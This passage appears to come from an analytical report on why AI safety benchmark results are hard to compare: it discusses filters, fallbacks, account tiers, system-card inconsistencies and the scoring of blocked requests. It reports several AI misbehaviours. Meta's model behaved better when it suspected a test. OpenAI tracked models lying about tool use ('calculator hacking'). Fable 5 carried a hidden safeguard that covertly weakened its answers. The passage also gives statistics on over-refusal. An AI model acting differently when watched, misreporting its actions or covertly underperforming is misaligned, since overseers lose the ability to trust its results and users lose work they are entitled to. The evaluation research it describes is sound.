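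On identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The paper defines a refusal slightly differently in its methods and its results, and one passage gives the range as 0.6% to 94.9%. Both ranges span more than 94 percentage points.

Anthropic's four models were among the six that refused most. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a range of 6 to 78 in the most cautious calculation. Weidener and colleagues attribute this difference to Anthropic's whole access path, not just the model weights. Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 (99.8%) had the same reason code, "safety policy". The researchers argue that this uniformity suggests a small set of standard refusals, because a model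 that considered each case would presumably give more varied reasons.

The near-uniform reason codes are weaker evidence of a filter than they look. "Safety policy" was also the most common reason for refusals by other companies' models. And the researchers' rules assigned this code automatically, without asking the graders, to any response that a cloud provider's filter had blocked. If filters produced most of Anthropic's refusals, this rule alone would make the codes almost identical. The evidence of a filter would then be the blocks themselves, not the uniformity of the codes.

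A separate set of 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse provides more direct evidence. Anthropic's four models refused all 300 times, and Weidener and colleagues report that every refusal came back as filtered content. Even this may not be conclusive, because the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason in Anthropic's API. These prompts were also more openly harmful than the 141 in the main benchmark.

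The best support for the researchers' view may be that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have different weights, gave the same verdict in 697 of 703 matched trials. Many of those trials involved risky proteins, for which both models refused almost everything. But about 234 involved human proteins, for which each model refused only a third of the time, and the two versions disagreed on at most six of these. The trials ran at a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, a single model in Larsen's experiment gave inconsistent labels to 11% to 20% of harmful requests. If the refusals came from the models themselves, the two versions would probably have disagreed more often. A shared filter would explain the match, although similar training might also contribute.

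Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the questions about human proteins, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have trained the newer model to refuse more or put a stricter filter in front of it. A company can attach different filters to different models on the same API, so two versions tested through one access path may have different safeguards.

Weidener and colleagues also tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused every question about the two riskier kinds of protein under every prompt. For three models from other companies, overall refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce Claude's constant refusals, but so would training the model to refuse these questions regardless of the prompt. On the human proteins, however, Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate varied with the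 prompt, from 41.7% to 61.7%.

The evidence makes a filter plausible but can't show how much of the effect it explains, because the main comparison is between companies that each supply their own weights and access path. The researchers say that finding the mechanism will require tests that separate the APIs. Sending the same questions to one Claude snapshot through two access paths with different filters would be a start. The argument about Anthropic also doesn't explain the whole 94.5-point spread, since the models at both ends came from other companies.

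### Different accounts under the same model name

Two testers can get different systems even when they use the same access path, because a service may treat their accounts differently. The type of subscription matters most in the apps. In the spring of 2026, Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and selected GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. At about the same time, the McGill team's free account mostly received GPT-5.3-mini. Naming only ChatGPT and the season would therefore not show which models each team tested.

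OpenAI allows some life sciences customers to apply for a less restricted version of its services, and approval can change the safeguards on its API. In RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the questions about human proteins. An approved laboratory that repeated the test might record far fewer refusals, and both results would be correct. Researchers would need to report which kind of account they used.

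An account's treatment can also change during a test. If OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold back a user's answer while it runs extra checks, and the user gets nothing if the checks fail. In a clear case, it blocks the user's safety identifier, the code a customer uses to tell its users apart, from all further requests to GPT-5. OpenAI says it can't currently reverse such a block. If an organisation's risky requests continue after a warning, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

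Suppose two testers run the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and OpenAI blocks one tester after prompt 400. If the prompts are grouped by subject, the blocked tester may have no results for the later subjects. The testers' scores would differ even if the model gave both the same answers to the first 400 prompts. OpenAI says it currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a benchmark on those subjects is more likely to trigger them than one on, say, hate speech.

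In the consumer app, a user's settings can depend on their estimated age. Steel and colleagues describe a system that OpenAI began introducing in ChatGPT in January 2026 to estimate whether a user is under 18. The estimate is based on the age the user gives, how long the account has existed and when the person uses it. If the system predicts that the user is a minor, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies restricted settings for teenagers. An adult can remove them by providing a live selfie or government ID.

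This could affect safety testers in particular. Researchers often create new accounts so that earlier conversations don't influence the results, but a new account gives the system little evidence of the user's age. A tester who also poses as a distressed teenager may look even more like a minor. The restricted settings could then produce more refusals than an older or verified account would get. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and Steel and colleagues note that none of the companies they examined publishes error rates for its age estimates.

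Apps are also harder to test repeatably in other ways. The McGill team couldn't always turn off memory of earlier conversations, though it found no sign that Claude or the other chatbots had referred back to them. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services or triggering their bot defences. They also warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automated use of its app, which could prevent others from legally repeating the test.

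### Cloud resellers and gateways

Customers can often buy the same model from its developer or from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. None of the side-by-side studies above sent the same safety prompts to both a developer's own API and a cloud company's, so they did not measure whether harmful compliance or over-refusal differs between the two.

There are good reasons to expect safety results to differ between access paths. Microsoft's customers can change its filters, and a flagged prompt might get an answer from a fallback model on Anthropic's API but only a refusal through a reseller. Gao and colleagues found differences between commercial Llama endpoints and Meta's weights, but they measured differences in text, many of which would not change a safety verdict.

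RefusalBench shows how a reseller can influence a published score, though it doesn't measure the effect. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models through Anthropic's API, OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. When Bedrock's own moderation blocked a response, they recorded a direct refusal by the model. A customer who reached the same model without Amazon's moderation might have received an answer. Counting the block as a refusal is reasonable if the score describes a system bought through Amazon, but it can mislead readers who think the score describes the model alone.

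The McGill figures have the same ambiguity, because the researchers don't know which company's servers handled each OpenRouter request. Repeating their API tests through the developers' own endpoints would show whether the gateway affected the results. It would also be cheap, since Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API fees for the entire audit.

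## What developers' safety reports compare from one version to the next

Developers can avoid most of the problems that outside testers face because they have the weights, can switch off the filters and know which version is running. When they release a model, they usually publish a safety report, known as a model card or system card, that compares the new model's scores with those of older and rival models. The scores in a row of the comparison table may come from different configurations, test versions and dates, although readers will naturally assume they are comparable.

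### CyberGym scores in two xAI cards

CyberGym measures hacking ability by having an AI agent reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published on 14 July, gives CyberGym scores for three models. The Grok 4.6 card of 12 August gives scores for the same three and two more.

| Model | July card | August card |
|---|---|---|
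| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 83.6% |

In July, xAI tested Grok 4.5 without its standard safeguards to measure its ability to reproduce vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to reproduce any, so xAI gave it 0.0% and explained the refusals in a footnote. Claude's score therefore measured refusal rather than ability. But on a test of AI research tasks in the same card, xAI left refused tasks out of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the 29 tasks and GPT-5.5 refused one.

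For the August card, xAI took its rivals' scores from their own system cards where it could, using runs without safeguards. Opus 4.8's score rose 78 points although the model had not changed, and it finished less than one point behind Grok 4.5. GPT-5.5 gained eight points and overtook Grok 4.5. In July, xAI had not specified which safeguards were active for GPT-5.5, so refusals may have lowered its first score too.

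Copying the rivals' scores may have introduced a different mismatch, because an agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. xAI ran Grok 4.6 in its own harness, Grok Build, and the other companies may have used different ones.

Grok 4.5's score fell by 1.4 points between the July and August cards, and xAI doesn't explain why. The drop is small, but it is twice the improvement xAI reports for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6's score is 0.7 points above Grok 4.5's August score but 0.7 points below its July score.

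### Were the safeguards on?

Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% in both cards on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant biology. In July, xAI described this as accuracy "under release-tracked safeguards", a phrase it also uses for the standard protections in a refusal test. In August, however, it said the biology and chemistry tests ran without production safeguards unless otherwise noted, and WMDP-Bio has no such note.

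Both labels could be correct if multiple-choice questions never triggered the safeguards. Or xAI may have mislabelled the test in July, or copied the July figure into a section whose general description didn't fit it. If the July label is right and the filters blocked some questions, Grok 4.5 could have answered more questions correctly than its score suggests, and the real drop to Grok 4.6's 90.0% is larger than the small one reported.

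The two cards share many other tests. In the table below, higher scores on the first three tests mean more potentially dangerous knowledge, and lower scores on the rest mean safer behaviour.

| Test | Grok 4.5, July card | Grok 4.5, August card | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Chem | 87.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| VCT (practical virology) | 65.5% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
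| Harmful requests answered | 1.1% | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT (public jailbreak test) | | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| HackerBench (harmful hacking requests) | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.67% | 0.67% | 1.90% |

xAI probably copied most of the old figures, although it doesn't say so. If it had sampled new answers for all these tests, at least a few of the scores would probably have changed slightly. The CyberGym score did change, and StrongREJECT is new for Grok 4.5, so xAI may have run those tests again or for the first time.

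Copying an old score is reasonable if the test hasn't changed, but at least two of these tests may have changed. In both cards, xAI describes its set of jailbreaks as "continuously updated". The fall from 0.73% to 0.04% could therefore be partly due to different attacks. On StrongREJECT, the share of successful attacks more than doubled.

The self-harm test may also have become stricter. In July, the score was the share of cases in which the model neither refused nor directed the user to help. The August card adds that a model also fails if it refuses without directing the user to help, or if it misses an implied crisis. If xAI scored only Grok 4.6 under this rule, the rule alone could explain the rise from 0.50% to 0.84%. xAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error for the tests in the table, so chance can't be ruled out either.

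### Corrections and clearer labels

The August card is still an improvement. xAI states near the start of its cybersecurity section that the capability tests ran without production safeguards and that a separate test, HackerBench, measures refusals with them on. xAI also tested rivals with their standard safeguards on, so HackerBench compares complete systems. It reports that GPT-5.5 refused 1.1% of harmless tasks and the other systems refused none. For many of the coding and office tests, xAI names the outside organisation that ran them.

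The card begins with a dated list of changes, including the four corrections of 17 August, one of which was to HackerBench. The list omits the old values, so a reader who didn't save the first edition can't tell how large the errors were or whether they had made Grok look safer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar list. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test that it had run with the wrong settings. The same day, it reported updating some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its instructions and limits. It added a note to the original results and published Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix, alongside information about two newer models. This gave readers a baseline on the updated tests, whereas xAI's self-harm score for Grok 4.5 may not have an equivalent baseline.

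### What each developer tests

OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on Astra without the system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. The same card also reports tests with safeguards on. OpenAI left the teenage protections on when it tested answers to under-18s. For conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested Astra with a safeguard that collects warning signs from a user's other conversations.

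A deployed system sometimes includes a second model. GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model, can hand difficult questions to one of the company's text models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests run with this option on, to match how customers use the model. A new text model could therefore change GPT-Live's safety score even if the voice model stayed the same. OpenAI also had people attack GPT-Live with no system-level protections, so the card covers both configurations, but with different tests.

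For older models, OpenAI reports scores from the latest versions, which may differ from the scores it published at launch. This helps customers decide whether to replace the GPT-5.6 Sol on sale today. But readers can't add up the improvements reported in successive cards, because the baseline may have changed between cards. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable, since its policies, graders and prompts also change. According to The Next Web (2026), nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced any of its Astra figures when the model came out.

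Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the bare model (without guardrails or the production system prompt), a helpful-only variant, and the deployed product, Meta AI. Meta warns that the Meta AI results apply only to the time around launch, because the system behind the product may change often.

The summary scorecard puts results for the bare model and the deployed product in the same column, as does the one in Meta's later report on Muse Spark 1.1. In it, Muse Spark refused 99.6% of severe requests for help with cyberattacks and 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests. An asterisk marks the first figure as a result for the deployed product, but the second comes from the bare model. The deployed product refused 17.6% of the harmless requests in its Thinking mode and 30.3% in its default Instant mode. A reader who took both scorecard figures as results for the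 deployed product would therefore think it refused fewer harmless requests than it did.

Meta's comparisons with rivals also mix different test conditions. Meta tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud APIs, and notes that the results don't reflect any extra protections in those companies' apps. Its refusal scores for dangerous biology, 98.0% for Muse Spark and 75.4% for GPT-5.4, therefore compare Meta's consumer product with a rival's API. Other scores come from the rivals' own cards. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Meta discloses in a footnote that it used all 40 challenges for Muse Spark, while Anthropic's figure for Claude covers 37.

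| Report | Configuration tested | Source of comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Final deployed version unless stated; safeguards off for most capability tests and on for HackerBench | Grok 4.5 scores mostly match the July card; rivals' scores partly from their own cards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mostly without system-level safeguards; some tests with them | Latest versions of OpenAI's older models |
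| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Final version unless stated; one of two sets of safeguards, depending on the test | Rivals' scores mostly from published results |
| Muse Spark | Bare model, helpful-only model or deployed product, depending on the test | Rivals tested through cloud APIs; some scores from their own cards |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

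Anthropic generally runs each test on only one of the two products and states in the card which one it used. It uses Mythos to show the model's underlying abilities and Fable to show what ordinary customers experience. Giving both products the same prompts would show how much the extra safeguards contribute.

However, Anthropic describes Mythos inconsistently, saying in the summary that it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable and in the overview of its testing that it has "no safeguards". Anthropic may have switched all the filters off for its tests and left some on for Mythos customers. If so, "Mythos 5.1" refers to two systems, and the test results may overstate how much risky help approved customers can get.

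Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos, although most people can use only Fable. Mythos gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and the system prompt on claude.ai improved its behaviour. The results probably apply to both products on subjects that Fable's extra safeguards don't cover. They are less informative about how Fable handles biology and cybersecurity, where its filters may block the request first.

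Anthropic used the same reasoning for the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because "they are the same underlying model". That inference is reasonable for answers that Fable 5 writes itself. But Anthropic later revised the published card to reflect a changed safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. When the new safeguard is triggered, an Opus model answers instead, and a test of Mythos 5 can't show how that model will answer.

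Comparisons of safeguards can also use a baseline that no longer exists. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did "at launch". If Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's safeguards, a customer who compares the two models today may find a different gap.

### Tests built from an older model's failures

OpenAI's production benchmarks consist of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the failure rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way can also make a new model look better than it is.

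Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and both fail on 30 of the same prompts. The two models are equally safe on the full set. If the developer builds a benchmark from the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 70%.

Real benchmarks are less extreme, because developers combine failures from several models and a model may pass a prompt it once failed. But the bias can be substantial. OpenAI acknowledges it for one set of jailbreaks, saying that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected" because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. Half of those attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. This helps show that Astra didn't just learn to resist one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

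### Predicting behaviour after release

OpenAI's researchers have checked how well such benchmarks predict what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared them with a method that replays real conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user's message.
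2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Use another model to grade the answers, and calculate how often each type of misbehaviour occurs. This is the prediction.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They analysed the earlier versions retrospectively.

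For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts from OpenAI's system cards. The prompts don't cover deception or other misaligned actions. When those categories are included, with the same threshold, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

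The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that the simulation can predict changes, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much rarer than others, so even a forecast of no change could have a high correlation. The researchers compared the simulation with that forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 where they didn't.

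The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with real use. The model and the conversations came from the same deployment, so any large gap had to come from differences in the software and tools around the model. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, no prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Although OpenAI had full access to the weights, it failed to reproduce its own deployed system because it generated the test answers with different software from the software that served its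 customers. OpenAI says it has since fixed this mismatch.

Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during a single version's deployment than from one version to the next. They point out that OpenAI updated system prompts during these deployments and that users' requests may have changed as well. In a comparison based on one week of each version, this variation could therefore look like an effect of the new model.

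The study excluded traffic from the API and business accounts, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for those customers. But outsiders could use a version of it through a public endpoint. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. Using these older conversations, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private conversations. An outsider's evidence would be weaker than OpenAI's, but it wouldn't be limited to prompts that an older model had failed.

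### When the model recognises the test

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The main clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file named `solution.py`. Private tests were as easy to recognise as public ones.

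A model may recognise a test when asked without changing its behaviour because of it. In April 2026, Meta looked for evidence that Muse Spark's behaviour did change. The testing organisation Apollo Research had found that the model showed more awareness of being tested than any other it had examined. Meta used a classifier to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, then compared the scores of answers with and without such signs.

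Meta found that its model scored better on 3 of 20 alignment evaluations, by a statistically significant margin, when it identified them as likely tests. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model.

| Test | Answers with suspicion | Score with suspicion | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench (declining unanswerable questions) | 8.5% | 82% | 57% |
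| CharXiv Missing Images (inventing details of absent images; lower is better) | 7.0% | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval (following the right instructions when they conflict) | 6.8% | 87% | 82% |

The effect on the overall scores was probably small. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have improved the AbstentionBench score by about 2 percentage points, CharXiv by about 1 and IHEval by less than half a point. Suspicion may not have caused the difference at all. A question with an obviously missing image, for instance, may be easier both to recognise as a test and to answer correctly. But Meta could detect only the suspicions the model wrote down, so these estimates could be too low.

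The model was suspicious in an average of 17.6% of answers on public benchmarks, compared with 1.0% on Meta's internal tests. (The report's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%.) Meta suggests that the model may have read about the public benchmarks during training, or that the internal scenarios seemed more realistic. All three affected tests were public. DeceptionBench is also public, but the model's deception score there showed no significant difference, even though it was suspicious in 36% of answers.

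Public benchmarks are therefore at a disadvantage for comparing versions. A newer model may have trained on more discussion of the benchmark, so its score could improve partly because it recognises the questions. Keeping the prompts private would reduce this risk but prevent other testers from repeating the work, and OpenAI's results suggest that a private test can still look like a test to the model. Outsiders are also less likely to notice the problem. Meta couldn't repeat its analysis on competitors' models because it couldn't see their full reasoning, and most users of a public endpoint can't see it either.

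## How blocked, rerouted and failed requests are scored

A benchmark run through a public endpoint rarely returns a full set of answers from the model being tested. Filters block some prompts, a fallback model answers others, and a few requests fail because a server is busy or the tester's software times out. The tester has to decide how to score each of these cases, and that choice can change which of two model versions looks safer.

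### One set of results, three rates

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a system. Filters block 300 prompts, 50 requests time out, and the model answers the other 650, counting refusals as answers. Of those answers, 26 are harmful. The company then releases a new version with a stricter filter. This time filters block 600 prompts, 50 requests time out, and the model answers 350. Of those answers, 20 are harmful.

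| Scoring rule | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Count blocks and timeouts as safe | 26 of 1,000 = 2.6% | 20 of 1,000 = 2.0% |
| Count blocks as safe, drop timeouts | 26 of 950 = 2.7% | 20 of 950 = 2.1% |
| Drop both | 26 of 650 = 4.0% | 20 of 350 = 5.7% |

The new version looks safer under the first two rules and less safe under the third. The first two estimate how often people who send these prompts get harmful help. The third covers only the prompts the model answered. A stricter filter can raise that rate without any change to the model, for the same reason that v can rise in the formula for S. With samples this small, chance could also produce any of these differences.

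Dropping the timeouts barely changes the scores, but the missing answers could change them a lot. If all 50 missing answers for each version would have been harmful, the old version's rate would be 7.6% instead of 2.6%, and the new version's 7.0% instead of 2.0%. The two versions would tie if the new version's missing answers included six more harmful ones than the old version's. Timeouts are also unlikely to be a random sample. A short time limit, like the 60 seconds that misled Sarkar, cuts off long answers first, and detailed harmful instructions are usually longer than a refusal.

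Counting timeouts as safe is hard to defend in any case, since a service that crashed on every request would get a perfect score.

### Policy errors in the o3-mini test

In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and three colleagues at two Spanish universities tested a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini before its release (*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, 2025). They used ASTRAL, a tool in which one language model writes harmful prompts and another grades the answers. The prompts covered 14 subjects in styles that ranged from slang to role-play. Of the 10,080 prompts, 4,491 (45%) returned an error citing a policy violation.

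The researchers suspected that a filter had stopped these prompts before they reached the model, and they counted the errors as safe. They acknowledged that this made their study a test of OpenAI's whole API rather than of o3-mini alone, which they had no way to test. They checked by hand every answer that the grader had marked unsafe or uncertain and confirmed 87 as harmful, or 0.86% of all prompts. Without the blocked prompts, the rate is 1.56%.

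The choice matters more for the paper's comparison with older models, none of which had returned policy errors. On the 3,780 prompts that the tests had in common, the grader flagged 49 of o3-mini's answers and 95 from Llama 2, the safest of the earlier models. That is 1.3% against 2.5%. But the filter had blocked 2,034 of o3-mini's prompts, and without them its rate is 2.8%, so its lead over Llama 2 disappears. (These are the grader's flags before manual checking, because the researchers had not checked Llama 2's answers by hand.)

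In a second paper, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) compared o3-mini with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they ran on their own server. They confirmed that o3-mini gave harmful answers to 15 of 1,260 prompts (1.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 to 151 (12.0%). OpenAI's filter had blocked 565 of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 ran without a filter, so the tenfold difference is not a comparison of the models alone.

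o3-mini may still be the safer model. To match DeepSeek's total, it would have had to give harmful answers to 136 of the 565 blocked prompts, or 24%. It did so for only 2.2% of the prompts that got through. The blocked prompts were probably more openly harmful than the rest, which could make them easier for a model to refuse, but only a run without the filter could settle the question.

Arrieta and colleagues didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the filter after the beta, so they advised the company to rerun the blocked prompts if it removed the filter. They reported the blocks separately, so readers can recalculate the scores under a different scoring rule.

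### Separating hard blocks from written refusals

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and images, and divided the refusals of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 into two kinds. System-level refusals are hard blocks, which return an error or nothing, and model-level refusals are ones the model writes itself.

GPT-5 refused more often than Gemini on every type of task. On tasks that called for a text answer, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model and most of Gemini's came from the system. On tasks that called for an image, both services gave only system-level refusals, perhaps because they apply extra filters to image generation.

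This makes Gemini's text refusals look more vulnerable than GPT-5's to a change in filters. If a reseller offered both models with weaker filters, GPT-5 would probably keep most of its refusals and Gemini might lose many. A single refusal rate would not have shown this difference. However, the method relies on the outward appearance of a refusal, so a polite stock sentence from a filter could be mistaken for the model's own reply.

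*UniSAFE* also leaves the denominator of its attack success rate unclear. Lee and colleagues define the rate as the share of "generated outputs" that are harmful, but they average their risk rating over all prompts and rate every refusal 0. Read literally, these definitions exclude hard blocks from the attack success rate but count them as the best possible result in the risk rating. A stricter filter could then raise the attack success rate while lowering the average risk rating. Lee and colleagues may, however, have used all the prompts for both measures.

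They also avoided making the requests too explicit, because simple filters would often block explicit ones, and those blocks would reveal little about the model. This gives a tester more answers to grade, but the tester can't use the block rate on these prompts to predict the rate on more explicit ones.

### How Claude Fable 5's fallback changed

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests were rerouted to Claude Opus 4.8, and the switch was visible. API customers had to turn this fallback on.

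Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard, hidden from users, that limited its help with developing advanced language models, including work on training infrastructure and chip design. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model in these cases, according to the original system card, which the blogger Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic has since rewritten its description of the safeguard.

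No scoring rule could have handled the deliberately weakened answers correctly, because testers could not distinguish them from Fable 5's best effort. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Few prompts in an ordinary safety benchmark would have triggered it, but a test of AI research skills might have triggered it repeatedly and underestimated the model.

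A day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". After these accusations, Anthropic announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

The safeguards kept changing after they became visible. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks a reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving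 Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By then, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

A tester who sent the same biology prompts to Fable 5 on 10 June and 10 August would therefore have used the same model name, but the filter and the substitute would have been different.

### What the API returns now

Anthropic's API does not return a classifier refusal as an error, so software that counts only errors will miss it. Even in a batch, a refused item has the result type "succeeded". The response normally includes one of five categories: cyber, biology, frontier language models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or general harms. But Anthropic warns that the category can be empty, so testers should identify refusals by the stop reason.

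If the tester has turned fallback on, a marker in the response shows where the model changed, and a separate list records every attempt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the marker includes the category of the original refusal, but UK AISI states in its guide to Inspect that the API doesn't report the category when a fallback model answers. One of these documents may be out of date, and a tester who saves the raw responses can check.

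Several details of the service affect what the grader sees:

- If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 partway through an answer, the result depends on whether the tester receives the text in pieces as the model writes it. With this option, called streaming, the fallback model continues from Fable 5's partial text, so the answer has two authors. Without it, the fallback model starts again.
- After a fallback, the API can send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. In a long simulated attack, one flagged message could mean that the rest of the conversation tests Opus.
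- If the fallback model is overloaded or the tester has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. A fast run could therefore record more refusals than a slow run with the same prompts.

### The meaning of "with fallback"

A score labelled "with fallback" measures a system of at least two models. Suppose Fable 5's classifiers block 400 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the model gives harmful answers to 12 of the remaining 600. Without fallback, the harmful-compliance rate is 1.2%. With fallback, Opus answers the 400 blocked prompts. If eight of those answers are harmful, the rate rises to 2.0%, even though Fable 5 behaved the same way in both runs.

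The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback for biology because it is less able than Fable 5 to help a malicious user. A grader that only labels answers safe or harmful would miss that difference, so it helps to report how many harmful answers each model wrote.

The label should also state the share of prompts that fell back. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The 95% figure describes ordinary use, but in a benchmark of requests about hacking and pathogens, Opus might write most of the answers.

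In a changelog entry dated 11 June, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three parts of its system card. The two products have the same weights, so the name on a figure may be a reader's only clue to which safeguards were active.

### Retries

Retrying after a refusal gives the system another chance to produce a harmful answer. If a model helps with a harmful request 5% of the time, up to three independent retries after a refusal raise that chance to 18.5%. This is a fair estimate of how often a persistent attacker could succeed, but it can't be compared with a score from single attempts. Retries have no effect if a filter makes the same decision every time.

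Software defaults can introduce this difference without the tester noticing. Inspect offers two standard agents, programs that take a model through a task in steps. One retries up to three times after a refusal, and the other doesn't retry. If the model still refuses, Inspect normally sends the refusal for scoring. On a capability test it typically gets zero, the same as a failed attempt, so readers can't tell the two apart from the score. Claude Opus 4.8's 0.0% on CyberGym in xAI's July card had the same ambiguity. Testers can make Inspect raise an error after a refusal instead, but by default the first such error stops the whole run.

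Retrying technical failures is usually reasonable, because an overloaded server has little to do with whether an answer would have been harmful. Timeouts are an exception. For example, a model might refuse a prompt half the time and give long harmful instructions the other half, with half of those long answers timing out. On the first attempt, 50% of runs would end in a refusal, 25% in a harmful answer and 25% in a timeout. If the tester retried until an answer arrived, one in three final answers would be harmful instead of one in two. A longer time limit would remove this bias.

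Anthropic recommends sending a refused request to a different model, since the same model will usually refuse again. This is sensible for a developer whose customers need answers, but in a benchmark it replaces the refusal the tester was trying to measure with another model's response.

### Choosing a rule

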